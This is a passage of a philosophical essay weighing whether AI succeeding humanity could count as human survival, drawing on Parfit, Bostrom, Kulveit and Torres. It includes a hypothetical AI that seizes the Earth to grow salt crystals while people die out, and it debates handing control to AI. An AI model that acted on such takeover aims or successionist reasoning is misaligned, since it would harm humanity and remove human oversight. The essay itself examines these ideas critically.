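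Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is that somebody in the future has the right psychological connections to the person, such as memories, intentions, beliefs and traits of character, even if that somebody isn't the same person. The connections can be direct or run through a chain. A woman of eighty may remember nothing from the age of five, but she remembers being forty, at forty she remembered being twenty, and so on.

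Parfit also compared people to nations and clubs, so his reasoning extends naturally to humanity. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. Parfit thought that whether it is the same club could be an empty question. Someone who knew who had joined, what they did and when they stopped would know everything about the case, even without an answer.

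"Is it still humanity?" may be an empty question too. If it is, successionists can answer anyone who thinks losing the species' name would be a disaster in itself, but they can't offer the name as reassurance either. They have to say what would survive, which could be biological, psychological or cultural continuity. Biological continuity depends on birth. A whole society's psychological continuity depends on overlapping lives, as people who remember the 1940s teach people who will remember the 2040s. Cultural continuity depends on passing on languages, skills, stories and customs, which strangers can do.

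Moravec thought machines could preserve psychological continuity too. In *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon copies a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer, until the program has the patient's whole mind and the skull is empty. Parfit's view gives some support to calling this survival, because he didn't think psychological connections had to depend on the same brain. But his view doesn't support saying that anyone survives as a newly built AI.

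### An heir that wants salt

Suppose developers train an AI on everything people have ever written, and its only aim turns out to be growing the largest possible salt crystals. It takes over the Earth, and people die out. The table compares this AI with two other heirs.

| | People in the year 2600 | Copies of human minds | The salt-growing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people's actions bring it about? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
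| Biological descent | Yes | No | No |
| Memories and intentions | Through overlapping lives | Yes, at first | No |
| Human writing | Whatever people have kept | Whatever the copies keep | All of it, while it is useful |
| Human aims | Some, much changed | Most, at first | None |

The AI's strongest claim to carry humanity on is its knowledge of human culture. It could recite the *Iliad* and explain why a joke is funny, and it would know more history than any historian. But it would do these things only if they helped it grow salt, and it would delete the *Iliad* if it ran short of storage. Even if it kept everything, it would only be an archive. Clay tablets from the palaces of Mycenaean Greece lay in the ground for some three thousand years before Michael Ventris deciphered their script in 1952, but the survival of the writing did not keep palace life going.

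An AI's psychological continuity with humanity looks weaker than its reading of human writing suggests. A swindler might study a dead man's diaries until he knows the man's childhood, his handwriting and what he called his wife, and can pass for him at the bank. The swindler wants the money, and it would be grotesque to tell the widow that her husband had in some sense survived. The AI would stand in much the same relation to everyone who ever wrote anything down. It wouldn't have even that much of most people who ever lived, because they wrote nothing.

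If the AI had different aims, a good deal of human culture could stay alive. The AI would have to care about the things people care about, tell the jokes to other minds that laughed, and carry on with the physics and the music. Parfit seems to have been open to this. Near the end of *On What Matters*, he wrote of the importance of humanity having "descendants or successors". But the individuals who died to make room would still have lost everything that Parfit thought mattered in their survival. Humanity's continuation could not make up for that, because humanity has no point of view separate from those of individual people.

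### If nobody is home

An heir with all the right aims might still feel nothing. Bostrom described a world of technological marvels with no conscious beings in it as a "Disneyland without children". Faggella's argument would fail in such a world, because the torch would have gone out. Rees's title also makes stepping aside conditional on consciousness. The argument from ancestry would be less damaged, since an unconscious machine could still be a descendant, but the ancestry would seem much less worth having.

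Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI is conscious. Asking it is little use, because an AI that has read millions of descriptions of grief can describe grief whether or not it has ever felt any. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one.

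Successionists could reply that every year spent waiting for certainty loses a year of the wonderful experiences AI might have. Bostrom considered a similar tradeoff in 2003. He argued that if what matters is the total amount of good experience in the long run, reducing the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that reasoning, even someone who cared only about that total should want to be sure before letting AI succeed humanity.

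### Nobody asked

Most people would presumably refuse to let machines succeed them. Kulveit argues that most humans want their children to inherit the future, and that successionists could therefore get their way mainly by "force or trickery". Sutton agrees that change should be voluntary, but this fits badly with his argument that succession is inevitable. That argument begins from the fact that nobody can get humanity to agree on how to run the world, and if so, nobody can get humanity to consent to succession either.

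One reply is that no generation consents to the next one, but children don't usually kill their parents, and a person who dies at ninety hasn't been replaced against her will. Kulveit would still object if everyone stopped having children and left the world to AI, on behalf of the people who might have lived and the ancestors who struggled to get us here. The appeal to possible people is risky for him, because if people who never exist can have a claim on the future, so can machines that never exist. A simpler objection is that everyone would have to agree to stop having children, and there will always be people who want them.

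Handing control to AI is a milder proposal than replacement, and people argue about it more. A piece from Forethought defends the right kind of handoff, in which AI makes most of the important moral decisions. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who expects a benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. He said he would prefer a different outcome but feared death more. People could live under such a ruler for a long time, but they would have given up the power to reverse the decision, so consent in 2026 wouldn't show that their grandchildren agreed.

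Connor Williams writes in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that handover is extremely unpopular with the public. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejected it in late November. Williams doubts that Amodei means it, citing Amodei's writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders.

### Loyalty or prejudice

In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. The philosopher Peter Singer had made the word famous in the 1970s, when he argued that an animal's pain doesn't matter less just because the animal isn't human. Successionists ask why species should affect who inherits the Earth if it doesn't affect how much a being's pain counts.

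*Why I am not a successionist* opposes succession out of a preference for one's own kind, like the preference for one's own family over strangers with similar qualities. It doesn't claim that only biological humans can have value. The author says that biology built this preference in, but that is a poor defence, since biology may also have built in hostility to outsiders, and racists also prefer what they regard as their own kind.

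The preference is easier to defend if it is only a refusal to be replaced. If a larger and happier nation offered to take over Iceland, on the understanding that the country's 400,000 or so people would die out, the Icelanders could refuse without believing that the newcomers' pain counted for less, and nobody would call them prejudiced. Bernard Williams made a related point in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who had good reasons for getting rid of us, and thought that anyone still weighing the aliens' case had misunderstood the situation, because the only question left was which side they were on.

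Loyalty of this kind has limits. It would entitle the Icelanders to keep their island, but not to enslave the people who had asked for it. If AI systems turned out to be conscious, partiality toward humans might justify refusing to hand over the Earth to them, but not treating them cruelly.

### Believing what is bearable

Kulveit raises a different kind of objection, about why people become successionists. People who build AI mostly know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and they also want to think of themselves as good. They may grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete. They have learned to associate technology with progress, and they want to be on the winning side of history. All this is uncomfortable. Kulveit argues that ideas spread when they relieve such discomfort, and that successionism does so by letting people who may be building a catastrophe see themselves as parents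 of a glorious new species.

Kulveit says he is setting aside whether successionism is true, though he also says he thinks it is false and dangerous. A reader's comment below *The Memetics of AI Successionism* pointed out that the same kind of explanation works for belief in AI risk, which may appeal to people because it gives them a secret of enormous importance. Kulveit partly agrees, and has similar worries about the spread of pessimism about AI. But he thinks successionism needs the explanation more, because it doesn't help anyone predict or build anything and almost no philosophers endorse the forms he describes.

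Explaining why people hold a belief can't show that the belief is false. If a bathroom scale reads 70 kilograms for everyone, you can't learn your weight from it, but you may still weigh 70 kilograms, and you need another scale to find out. If Kulveit is right, the fact that many AI researchers find succession acceptable shouldn't reassure anyone, but their arguments still need checking. Counterarguments have shown that some of them are weak.

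It is also unclear whether Kulveit is right. He offers no survey or experiment, but his theory predicts that the pressure to believe is strongest among people closest to the work. Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, with higher support inside AI companies. This fits Kulveit's theory, but it fits equally well with the idea that people who already liked the prospect went to work on it. Handover also isn't the same as replacement, and the employee Teslo quotes sounds resigned rather than relieved.

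### When replacement sounds like survival

In June 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, then said yes. He added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, as Torres (2025) recounts in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. So his yes may have included futures that Douthat was asking him to rule out.

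The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, separates people who want to become digital beings themselves from those who want to build new ones that displace us. Torres thinks both plans would end the human species, because posthumans would have no use for ordinary people and would want the resources those people consumed. But that depends on what the posthumans cared about. Grandchildren with enhanced minds, for example, might still be fond of their unenhanced grandparents. Slow changes that people choose could also preserve most of what Parfit valued, so calling them "extinction" can be as misleading as calling the salt-growing AI a "continuation" of humanity.

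The researcher at Samuel's table was talking about a case much more like the AI. He argued that humanity lives on in AI because AI has absorbed human writing, which is part of humanity. But "humanity" can mean human beings or what they have made, and his argument switches between the two, so its conclusion could be true even if no human beings were alive. Similarly, biologists correctly say that dinosaurs never quite died out, because birds are dinosaurs, but *Triceratops* is still extinct. Birds are also biological descendants of earlier dinosaurs, while AI is not a biological descendant of humans.
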